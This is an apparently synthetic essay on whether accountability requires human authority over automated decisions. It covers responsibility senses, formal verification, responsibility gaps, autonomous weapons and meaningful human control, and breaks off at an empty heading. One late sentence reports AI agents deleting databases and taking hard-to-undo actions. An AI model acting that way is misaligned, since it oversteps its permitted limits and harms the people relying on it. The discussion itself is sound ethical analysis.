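# Accountability as a reason for human authority over automated decisions

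## What accountability, human authority and formal verification mean

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that a person would otherwise make, such as whether a household qualifies for food aid or whether a patient fits a clinical trial. The accountability argument for keeping people in authority over such software is that somebody must be able to answer for a decision that matters, and a computer cannot. The best-known version is the slogan that a computer can never be held accountable and must therefore never make a management decision. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, looked into the origin of a page bearing this slogan, apparently from a 1979 internal IBM training course. There is little evidence of where the page came from. Someone posted a picture of it in 2017, a flood destroyed the original in 2019, and IBM's archivist searched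 several times without finding a copy.

The slogan doesn't cover the hardest case, software that provably does what it should. Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a machine checking the proof, that a system or one of its outputs meets a precise requirement. If a benefits decision comes with a proof that it follows the rules, it is less obvious why a person must still be accountable for it.

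### Being responsible, in five senses

Suppose a bakery sells a cake labelled nut-free that contains almonds, and a customer ends up in hospital. The shop assistant stuck the label on. The owner knew that two similar cakes shared one roll of labels and had put off dealing with it.

The assistant is causally responsible because sticking on the label was one of the causes of the harm. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), which starts from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's list of senses of responsibility, defines a cause broadly, as a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. By this definition, the owner is also causally responsible, and so is the roll of labels, since things can be causes.

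Blameworthiness requires more. Porter and colleagues propose that a person deserves blame only if they could in practice have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the result, and fell short of a duty or an ordinary standard of care. The owner meets these conditions, but an assistant who had no way of telling the two cakes apart probably doesn't.

Liability is a legal matter, and a party can be liable even if nobody blames it. The bakery company may owe compensation for an employee's negligence (vicarious liability) or for a defective product. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability, whereas *What's my role?* (2024), on safety-critical AI systems, notes that a party can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution. The second description seems better, at least for employers.

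The customer can also fairly ask the assistant why that label went on that cake. The assistant owes a reply, but is not to blame if the reason is a good one. This is answerability, which means being open to a legitimate demand for one's reasons, whether or not one is at fault. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, argues that those who act owe reasons to the people their decisions affect, even if they already understand perfectly well what they are doing. Philosophers have several theories of what makes someone answerable.

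Accountability needs a second party with the standing to demand an explanation and the power to act on the answer. For example, a food inspector demands an explanation from a shop's owner, goes through the records, asks more questions, reaches a finding and may close the shop.

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, supplied the definition that fits this case. Bovens, a professor of public administration, was writing about the European Union and wanted a concept narrow enough to establish whether a given official is subject to accountability at all. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend what it did, the forum may question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit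 office or a journalist. Consequences include fines, a ruined reputation, and the forum blocking or amending the decision. They need only be possible, so an inspector who finds nothing wrong has still held the bakery to account.

Bovens distinguishes accountability from transparency and control, which are often mistaken for it. Transparency is at most a precondition, because an agency can publish all its records without any particular forum examining them. Control is too broad, since orders, budgets and laws direct conduct without requiring anyone to justify anything. Accountability is one form of control, and Bovens describes it as working after the fact, though officials who expect questions later will often adjust what they do now.

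Answerability is part of this relation. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* treats it as the first of three steps, in which the actor gives reasons to the forum. But writers use these terms differently. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" to mean deserving blame, which for Bovens would be only one possible outcome of an accountability process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility, accountability, liability and blameworthiness overlap in the literature generally.

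### What a formal verifier does

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, set out the standard procedure. A verifier takes three inputs:

1. a model of the system, S;
2. a model of its environment, E;
3. the property to verify, Φ, which is the specification: a precise mathematical statement of what the system must do.

For a self-driving car, Φ might require the car to keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves, and E would describe how other traffic can behave. The verifier then checks whether S, running in E, satisfies Φ, and returns yes or no. If the answer is no, it typically comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property. If the answer is yes, some tools also produce a certificate, a proof that other programs can check.

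Finding a proof and checking it can be separate jobs. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a person or an AI system writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it step by step and accepts it only if there are no gaps. This check requires no understanding of the subject, and the people who rely on it need not have read the proof. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The kernel accepted the proof, which runs to roughly 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes it as too much for any human to digest.

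Acceptance means that if the system behaves as S describes, the surroundings stay within E, and the logic and the checker are sound, then Φ holds in every case that the model covers. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs, report no functional-correctness defect in its roughly 10,000 verified lines since they completed the main proof in 2009. Over the same period, they found small defects in every class of unverified code around the kernel, including the code that starts it up. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the proofs' assumptions, including that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code are correct and that the hardware works as the formal model predicts. It also states that there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world.

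The other gap is between Φ and what people think Φ is. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code attached. The mathematics blog behind Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) examined the code. According to a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, around 38 of the 290 results with Lean code had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that all of the code did. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who started Xena, recommends four questions for any proof presented as checked in Lean, which Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. Software can do most of the checking for the last three, but the first needs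 someone who knows what the statement was supposed to mean. That is presumably why the Lean and Mathlib communities, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the statement of the Riemann hypothesis and its proof separately.

A failed formal check also needs careful interpretation. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, used a language model to translate the eligibility rules of CalFresh, California's food-aid programme, into logic. They then used a solver to test whether the explanations that agencies had given in 50 disputed cases were consistent with the encoded rules. If an explanation was inconsistent, it failed to justify the decision, and the solver identified the conflicting clauses. The decision itself might still have been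 right, because an agency can correctly refuse an applicant but give a reason that the law doesn't recognise.

Testing, auditing and explanation are easy to confuse with verification. Testing runs a system on chosen inputs, so it can reveal bugs but cannot show that none remain. The seL4 developers still run hundreds of tests for every code change, partly to check that the specification says what they intended. Auditing is an examination by an outside party, who chooses the standard. Bovens counts audit offices among the forums, and an audit office may find that a lawful scheme wastes money. A verifier would detect that only if Φ included a requirement not to waste money. Explanation gives a person reasons. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla point out that a notice to an applicant can look reasonable and complete while misstating the law, so an explanation may itself need to be verified.

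### Four kinds of human authority

Human authority over a decision is the recognised power of a person or institution to make it, set its terms, stop it or reverse it. A benefits programme like CalFresh can include all four powers. A caseworker can decide each application. The state's social services department publishes the rules that every decision must follow. An official could have the power to suspend an automated eligibility system that starts making errors. Applicants who are turned down can appeal to a state hearings division, which can overturn the result.

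A person can hold one of these powers without the others. Coeckelbergh gives the example of an automated anti-missile system, which militaries use because an attack may leave no time for human decisions. Nobody can decide the individual case or stop it in time, and nobody can undo a hit on the wrong aircraft. People can still set the rules for when to switch the system on and what it may fire at. Decisions about benefits are easier to reverse. Even if software decided every application, an appeal could still restore the money, although the household would have gone short in the meantime.

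A person can also have formal authority over a decision without real control over it. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), a theoretical account of how organisations commit themselves to AI-assisted decisions, holds that a signature amounts to authorisation only if the signer has access to the relevant uncertainty and an effective chance to alter, limit or refuse the action. *CORTEX* (2026), which proposes a layer of verified experience for AI agents, makes a related distinction between interpreting a rule and taking a professional or institutional decision. In consequential fields, it would treat the system's outputs only as support for the decision.

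### The argument in premises

With these terms the argument from accountability runs as follows.

1. Consequential decisions must be accountable.
2. Accountability requires someone who can answer for the decision.
3. A formal check cannot answer.
4. Answering for a decision requires authority over it.
5. So people must keep authority over consequential decisions.

If accountability is a reason for human authority, it applies even to a system that never makes mistakes, because the argument does not depend on accuracy. A different argument, that people should decide because they decide better, weakens whenever the software improves.

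Premise 3 doesn't establish the conclusion that only people can answer for a decision, because even if a proof checker can't, some other machine might. Coeckelbergh fills this gap by assuming that AI systems lack the freedom and awareness that responsibility needs, while citing a long debate about whether machines could be responsible agents and a proposal by Hanson to attribute responsibility to networks of people and things. Porter and colleagues exclude machines because machines cannot choose to act otherwise. They include institutions because they take an institution's moral agency to come down to that of its members.

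Hardly anyone rejects premise 1 outright; Bovens calls accountability a concept "that no one can be against". But the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and no person can justly be held responsible. If he is right, premise 1 may be impossible to satisfy.

Premise 2 has a rival in computer science. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), on matching patients to clinical trials, defines an accountable decision-maker as one that returns a decision, a trace of the logic behind it, the assumptions it relied on, and the conditions that would reverse it. The definition includes neither a person nor a forum. By Bovens's test, this is a very good first step towards accountability, but the other steps are missing. Defenders of this definition could reply that those four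 items are more useful to a patient turned away from a trial than a named official who has none of them.

Work by people who build such checks supports Premise 3. *ATA* (2025) describes a design for AI agents that attaches a formal proof to every decision. It presents the proof as an audit trail that people can scrutinise before they assign responsibility, and leaves the accountability process itself to organisations. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla go a little further and call their solver's output an accountability signal, but it would still be up to applicants, reviewers and oversight bodies to act on it.

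Premise 4 is the easiest to challenge. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* comes close to endorsing it, holding that answerability should be proportionate to influence and control. But some common practices count against it. Employers pay for wrongs they didn't commit, and in Bovens's description of hierarchical accountability, a minister answers to parliament for what lower-ranking staff have done. A defender can say that the minister did have authority over the staff and the rules, if not over the case. That reply may well save the premise, but it weakens the conclusion, because authority over rules is compatible with software that decides every case alone. Porter and colleagues, however, warn that when an automated system fails, blame and liability tend to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had neither the time nor the understanding to act differently.

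## Whether learning machines leave no one responsible

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) argues that programmers lose control when machines learn. It starts from an ordinary view that it is fair to hold people responsible only if they have control, meaning that they know the relevant facts, are free to decide, and have alternatives to choose from. The paper treats moral and legal responsibility together, which leaves it open to criticism.

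### How a learning machine escapes its manual

The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual. The manual sets out what the machine will do in normal use, so an operator who switches it on knows what to expect and accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, it has a flaw, and the maker is responsible. The manual can be unwritten, as with candles. Everyone knows how they work, so a person who burns down their house with one is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

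Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society absorbs the loss through taxes or insurance, as it does with other accidents. Matthias accepts that nobody is responsible for some harms, but he worries that learning machines will make such cases common.

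His main example is a lift system that uses reinforcement learning, which means it tries things out, measures how well they work and adjusts itself. Suppose a ninety-floor tower has sixteen lifts, and floor 34 hosts a week-long conference. Idle lifts should wait at that floor during the conference but not afterwards, and only a system that keeps learning can manage this well. Now suppose the system leaves an executive waiting on floor 34 for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, at considerable cost.

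The lift's operator did nothing wrong. The manufacturer built the lift properly, but it has since changed its own parameters to suit the traffic in the building, so the manufacturer could not predict or prevent the wait. The manufacturer could warn in the manual that the lift learns, but nobody would know from that what it will do on a given morning. Nobody had enough control to be responsible, so there is a responsibility gap.

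Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, restate the argument in four steps:

1. Programmers, manufacturers and users may be unable to predict what a learning machine will do in normal use.
2. So none of them fully controls the chain of causes that ends in the damage.
3. A person is responsible for something only if they have control over it.
4. So none of them is responsible, and since there are no other candidates, there is a gap.

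The move from step 1 to step 2 seems weak. A manufacturer who can't predict this particular wait can easily predict that someone will eventually wait a long time. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without adequately warning of the danger. He treats that as a separate point, and much of the later debate is about whether it is.

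Matthias also discusses a real system by Zhou and colleagues that learned to find lung-cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies. It is meant for places without an experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely but did much less to prevent false alarms. A healthy patient who gets a cancer diagnosis can suffer badly, emotionally and financially. Matthias thinks the programmer isn't responsible for this harm if the machine's limits were clear beforehand, because the programmer made the system favor the less dangerous kind of error.

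This seems a weaker case for a responsibility gap than the lift. The designers expected the false alarms and accepted them in exchange for fewer missed cancers. They may well deserve no blame for that, but a patient could still ask why they chose that balance, and they could answer. Matthias has shown that nobody is blameworthy here, but someone could still be answerable.

### Convergence, statistics and the verifying expert

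Matthias allows that the manufacturer might prove that the lift's algorithm will eventually converge to the optimum, the shortest overall waiting time for the building. The proof would not help the executive. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors before it converges, and its designer has to permit them. Even at the optimum, one person could still wait a very long time, because the proof is only about the overall wait.

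Matthias also doesn't think statistics can settle who is responsible. Even if 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their optimal performance, he argues, this is no guarantee against errors, and so "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". If one of the other 3% causes harm, we can't tell from that figure who should answer for it.

Marino and Tamburrini make a similar point about a branch of learning theory called PAC ("probably approximately correct"). Under a PAC guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rule will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases drawn from the same source as the training examples. Given enough examples, the designer can make δ and ε as small as they like. But the guarantee doesn't limit how bad the rare errors are, so a robot could satisfy it and still do something disastrous. The theory also assumes that one of the rules the system can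 choose from is close to the right one, but it is hard to say what the right rule is for a system that learns to recognise tigers from photographs.

Statistics still matter to responsibility. A manufacturer who knows the failure rate and sells the lift anyway has decided to risk other people's time.

Matthias considers having a human expert verify each of the cancer system's diagnoses and take responsibility for it, which he calls the trivial solution. He rejects this because the system is meant for places that have no expert, and he adds that nobody would need the machine if every machine could have one.

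That is right about the remote clinic but not in general, because checking an answer sometimes takes much less work than producing it, as with mathematical proofs. Biopsies are a mixed case. A pathologist could quickly confirm the suspicious cells that a machine has marked, but to confirm that a slide is clean, they would have to search all of it, which is the job the machine was supposed to take over.

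### Whether verification would close the gap

Matthias concludes that society can't do without learning machines, because planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis are tasks that "cannot be solved by simple, verifiable algorithms". This suggests that there would be no responsibility gap if the algorithms were verifiable. He more or less accepts this for old-fashioned software, where the programmer can explain every line, an observer can check the explanation, and the programmer is responsible for any error.

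He then describes how programmers gradually lost that position. An expert system reasons from stored rules, which people can still read and correct. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of connection weights rather than in a list. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the weights during use. In genetic programming, simulated evolution writes the program itself. Autonomous agents act where their makers may not see a fault until much later.

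Matthias's description of neural networks as black boxes, whose contents people could infer only by feeding in test patterns and observing the output, is now partly out of date. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found millions of patterns inside one of its Claude models that corresponded to recognisable concepts. When they artificially strengthened the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They also said that they had found only a fraction of what the model had learned, and as of 2026 nobody can list everything a large network contains.

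Researchers have also applied verification to neural networks, on a small scale. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved several properties of small networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. Matthias's worry about machine-written programs also seems overstated, because a verifier can check a program no matter who or what wrote it. He expected useful machines to keep training while in use, but developers usually fix the weights of a large language model before they release it. The model can still pick up new information from a conversation or stored notes, but the network in use is the same one that people tested.

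More importantly, the part of a system that someone verifies need not be the part that learns. The lift manufacturer could add a simple layer that overrides the learned controller whenever a passenger has waited five minutes, and prove that no call will go unanswered for more than ten minutes while the lifts are in working order. The controller underneath could still change in any way. The ten-minute limit could go into the manual, and a building manager who installed the lift would accept waits up to that length. If somebody waited for half an hour, either a lift was broken, and whoever maintains it would be answerable, or an assumption in the proof was false, and the manufacturer would be answerable. For this harm, verification restores the division of responsibility that Matthias thought learning had destroyed.

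Verification requires somebody to write down precisely what the system must do. Nobody can state precisely what makes an image of a cell an image of a cancer cell, which is a large part of why people train networks to recognise them. A verifier might prove that slightly brighter lighting never changes the diagnosis, but that would not prove that the diagnosis is right. So verification could close the responsibility gap only for harms that somebody can specify in advance.

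### Weapons and the duty to have someone responsible

Matthias's lift costs someone money, but the philosopher Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers a machine that commits a war crime. An autonomous aircraft, working as designed, deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and signalled that they want to surrender. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would be put on trial, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when a machine does it.

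The programmers are one candidate for blame, but if they warned buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, whoever sent it into battle took on that risk. And if the machine learns, it may make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Another candidate for responsibility is the commanding officer. Sparrow accepts that an officer who orders the use of a merely unreliable weapon is responsible for what it hits, just as an officer who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. But the more a weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choices.

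The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we could hold it responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy or remorse. No existing weapon came close to having that capacity. A machine that did have it would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human would not spare a life.

He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders don't control them, but who can't be fully responsible for what they do. The argument works only if both things are also true of the machines.

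*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* finds Sparrow's argument flawed and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle.

Matthias thinks society will have to live with learning machines, but Sparrow concludes that armies must not deploy them as weapons. He argues that a war is fought justly only if someone can be responsible for each death. In his view, a dead soldier's relatives have a right to know who is responsible and what the reasons were, and killing without offering them that treats the enemy like vermin. He accepts that accidents happen in war, but he rules out any weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.

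Sparrow also considers requiring a human operator to approve every use of lethal force. He thinks this avoids the problem in the short to medium term but won't last, because combat is becoming too fast for human decisions and the enemy can jam the communication link. He also points out that a pilot who decides to fire may be relying on a computer to tell friend from foe. If the computer is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible.

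Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree that someone must be responsible but think Sparrow overlooked the possibility that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. They call this a "blank check". It weakens the complaint about unfairness, since a general who agreed to the terms can hardly object to them later. But agreeing to take the blame for something doesn't make a person blameworthy. The proposal works better for answerability and liability, which people can take on by accepting a role. Armed forces may not honour such an arrangement, however. *A Moral Bind?* uses research on incentives within militaries to question whether another proposal for holding people accountable for autonomous weapons, by Taddeo and Blanchard, is feasible.

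### The wish to punish someone

The law could probably settle who pays when a machine causes harm. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the legal scholar Danaher pointed out that legislators can extend vicarious liability, make manufacturers pay without proof of fault, or set up an insurance fund for victims. He thought punishment was the harder problem.

He argues that people who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves to suffer for it. In experiments, people punish those who break a group's norms even at a cost to themselves. Carlsmith and Darley found that people who say they favour deterrence often punish according to what the offender deserves. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will look for culprits. But a robot lacks the mental capacities that would make it deserve punishment. Its makers would deserve it only if they intended the harm or were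 reckless or grossly negligent, and a machine that learns can do things they had no reason to expect. Large teams build these machines, so any remaining blame is spread thinly over many people. The result is a retribution gap, a desire for punishment with no fitting target.

Danaher concedes that a strict believer in retribution could deny that anything is missing, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. He worries about what people will do when their desire to punish someone goes unmet. They may pick a scapegoat, and they may lose faith in the law and take revenge themselves. After a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

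Danaher takes seriously the possibility that people would be content to blame the robot, much as Basil Fawlty in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers* thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Kim and Hinds found that people blamed a delivery robot more when it had more autonomy, and less when it explained what it was doing. Danaher worries that companies could exploit such tendencies by designing robots that draw blame away from the people who built them.

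Another reply is to give senior managers of robotics companies the kind of responsibility military commanders have for their troops, and to announce this in advance. Danaher's counterexample is Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general executed for war crimes his soldiers committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about the crimes. Such a strict rule punishes people who may not deserve it, but loosening it may leave nobody to punish.

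*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) challenges the desire for retribution with a debunking argument, which tries to explain the intuitions behind that desire in a way that gives us no reason to trust them. If the argument succeeds, people have no good reason to want someone punished, but many would still want it, so the danger of scapegoating would remain.

The retribution gap supports the accountability argument less than it first appears to, because the consequences in the relation Bovens describes need not be punishments. After a fatal crash, a carmaker could explain its design to an inquiry, compensate the family and change its software, even if no one deserved prison. The family might reasonably want more, but they would have received an account from someone with the power to put things right.

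### The case that someone is responsible after all

Marino and Tamburrini reject step 3 of the argument they reconstructed, at least for legal responsibility. Employers, parents and pet owners can be liable for damage they didn't do themselves, and producers often have to pay because they profit from the activity. None of them needs to have controlled the particular event. So Matthias's gap is at most a gap in moral responsibility, and he made it look wider by treating moral and legal responsibility together.

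A payment is not an explanation, however, and Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, tries to show that there is also someone who owes one. He keeps the premise that responsibility requires control and asks what commanders of autonomous weapons actually control. On his definition, a person has control over whether an outcome occurs if there is an order they can give such that:

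- if they gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
- if they did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Suppose a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and the drone mistakes surrendering soldiers for such targets and bombs them. The commander had no control over whether these soldiers died, because in similar situations the same order would have led the drone to bomb someone else, or nobody. But the commander did control the broader outcome that a drone was on patrol and might bomb somebody, because without the order there would have been no such risk.

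Himmelreich compares this to a killer who uses a machine that kills one of two people at random. The killer doesn't control which person dies, but nobody would excuse them for that reason. Since the killer has bad intentions and the commander may not, Himmelreich adds a second case. A mountain-rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is dangerous, and the climber and one ranger die. The rescue commander may be blameless, but still has to answer for the decision to take the risk.

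Defenders of the gap could shift their argument from control to knowledge and say that the drone commander couldn't have foreseen the mistake. Himmelreich replies that anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes hit the wrong target, and that armies test their weapons to find out how often.

This is a convincing case for answerability, which is mostly what Himmelreich claims. He leaves open when a commander is also blameworthy, and how improbable a harm can be before it no longer counts as part of the risk. The answer the commander owes may also explain little. In the lift example, the building's owner can explain why they installed a learning system (presumably to shorten most people's waits), but not why it left this executive on the 34th floor. A dead soldier's family might learn that the army had accepted a certain error rate, which is a reason for using the drone but not for killing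 him.

Himmelreich's account also implies that a proof about a weapon's behavior can reduce the risk a commander has to answer for. If a drone provably never fires outside a marked zone, a commander who deploys it is not risking deaths outside the zone, provided the proof's assumptions hold. The commander still has to answer for the remaining risk.

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, looks beyond the commander and argues that computing professionals have an ethical duty to take responsibility for the systems they design, even when they are not to blame for the harm. Some philosophers go further and hold that many people are responsible for harms caused by AI.

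Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, thinks that the whole debate is confused. As Danaher (2022) summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, there is no gap if we can trace the harm to a responsible human. If we can't, and it isn't fitting to hold the machine responsible either, then there is nobody it would be right to hold responsible, so nothing is missing and the demand for a culprit was a mistake. Tigard also suggests that it may be appropriate to attribute some kinds of responsibility to some machines.

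Tigard seems right that it makes no sense to insist on a culprit when nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. But that leaves open whether we should have created a situation in which nobody does. Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap makes this question clearer, because it requires that a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. When a hospital replaces a pathologist with a machine, the patient loses a person who could have answered for the diagnosis, even if it would now be confused to blame the machine.

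Part of the disagreement is about what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, connect this to an older dispute over reactive attitudes, the philosopher P.F. Strawson's term for responses such as resentment and gratitude. Matthias had earlier mentioned two meanings of responsibility: being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs when asked, and being an appropriate target of reactive attitudes. In the drone case, somebody can explain the decision to deploy the drone, but there may be nobody whom it would be fair to resent. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci later distinguished four responsibility gaps.

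### Whether a gap would be a bad thing

Even if responsibility gaps exist, someone has to show why they matter. In 2022, the philosopher Peter Königs asked defenders of the idea to explain more clearly when gaps occur and why anyone should be concerned about them. Himmelreich, who also has doubts, notes that by his definition animals create responsibility gaps too, since they act without being morally responsible, and few people regard that as a moral problem.

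The obvious reply is that, unlike with the animals, people choose to hand decisions to machines and could have chosen differently. Often, a responsible person used to make those decisions. This reply supports the accountability argument only where there was a real alternative, unlike in a village with no pathologist, where the machine replaces nobody.

Matthias has become gloomier about the gap and less inclined to single out AI. In a 2023 Irish Times interview, *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI*, he said that the gap was widening into a "responsibility abyss", but also that societies had already drifted into a much larger gap of their own making, in which big companies and the rich escape the rules that bind everyone else. The cases are less hypothetical than in 2004. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, describe AI agents that delete databases,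 advise patients and generate legal documents, often with results that are hard to undo.

Six years after the retribution paper, Danaher argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A physician might have the time and equipment to save only one of two patients, an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old. Danaher follows the philosophers Lisa Tessman and Bernard Williams in thinking that this is a real dilemma, because whichever patient the physician saves, the other had a claim too, and the choice leaves a moral stain. He finds it unconvincing to reply that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, or that the physician should simply save the patient with more good years ahead.

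Danaher describes three ways of coping with a tragic choice. People can persuade themselves that it isn't tragic, make it themselves and live with the consequences, or pass it on to somebody else. Each has drawbacks. Passing it to another person presumably just moves the burden, whereas a machine has no conscience. But using a machine helps only if we don't then look for a human to hold responsible, so anyone who wants the benefit has to accept that no one is responsible. Danaher claims only that this is sometimes worthwhile. If he is right, the premise that consequential decisions must be accountable has exceptions, including some matters of life and death.

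The Irish Times put the idea to Matthias, who replied that letting an AI decide is worse than throwing dice. Dice are at least random, whereas an AI system reflects the values of the people and cultures that produced it, and looks impartial only because we can't see how it decides.

His comparison with dice is a good test, because a hospital could already spare its physicians the choice by drawing lots. If it prefers a machine, that must be because the machine chooses better by some standard, and somebody has to choose that standard. This would be unavoidable in a formally verified triage system, because the specification has to state whether age counts and how much. Whoever writes it makes the tragic choice, in writing, for every future patient. That may still be an improvement for the physician at the bedside, who no longer has to choose between two people in the same room, but the family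 of the 80-year-old would know to ask whoever wrote the specification.

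## Meaningful human control as the way to keep someone responsible

Meaningful human control is control over an automated system that keeps people morally responsible for what the system does. If engineers and institutions can preserve it, Matthias's responsibility gap is a design fault they can avoid.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on autonomy in British weapon systems. Article 36's principle was that humans, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Others talked about keeping a human "in the loop", but someone can be in the loop and control very little. The word "meaningful" excludes such cases but doesn't explain what would count as meaningful control.

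### The weapons talks in 2026

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus, so any party can block an agreement. In September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts agreed on a non-binding report. The group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, said the report requires control and human judgment to ensure that these weapons comply with the law of armed conflict, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report also includes measures on responsibility and accountability.

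Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes in the final negotiations, and that the draft lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. According to a Washington Post story summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, the draft also lost a requirement for people to review an AI system's chosen targets before an attack.

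The remaining wording leaves states a lot of room to decide what human control means. In March the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint. The final text has "control and human judgment", which Turkey said does not mean constant direct control over a weapon at every phase of its use, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control. The United States also sought flexibility about how people exercise judgment, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

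In October, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). But the convention's review conference in November agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported. The experts can recommend making the accord a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), so a treaty is still possible.

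Accountability is one of the issues in dispute. In den Bosch said in March that some people see a gap in the law of war, because it places obligations on states and individuals but not on machines. In *Box V* (2026), a statement to the experts that month, Stop Killer Robots welcomed a sentence in the draft to the effect that nobody can transfer responsibility or accountability to a machine. That sentence doesn't settle which person is responsible or what would make them responsible.

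### Guidance control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to work out what kind of human control would keep someone responsible. They started from theories of when people are responsible for their own ordinary actions.

Some philosophers think that responsibility requires a special human power to escape the ordinary influence of causes. On that view, handing a decision to a machine might be enough to end human responsibility for it. Compatibilists think a person can be responsible even if their actions have causes like any other event, so long as the person has the right kind of control. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza called this guidance control. They looked at the mechanism behind an action, meaning the process that led the person to do it, and set two conditions:

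- The mechanism responds to reasons. In many circumstances it would recognise the relevant reasons, and in at least some it would lead the person to act on them.
- The mechanism is the person's own. They have taken responsibility for it, which means they see, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that other people may react to them morally because of this.

A man with severe agoraphobia sees someone in the street who needs help and knows he should go out, but can't. His mechanism fails the first condition. Someone acting under brainwashing fails the second, because the process that moves them belongs to somebody else. But a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, knowing that it is random, is still responsible for the result.

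Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then treat an automated system, together with the people and interfaces around it, as part of the mechanism through which people act. A person's deliberation is theirs alone, but hundreds of people may have contributed to a drone, and none of them may regard its decisions as their own. They therefore restate both conditions for systems involving many people, with responsiveness to reasons becoming tracking and ownership becoming tracing.

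### Tracking: the wolf and the snow

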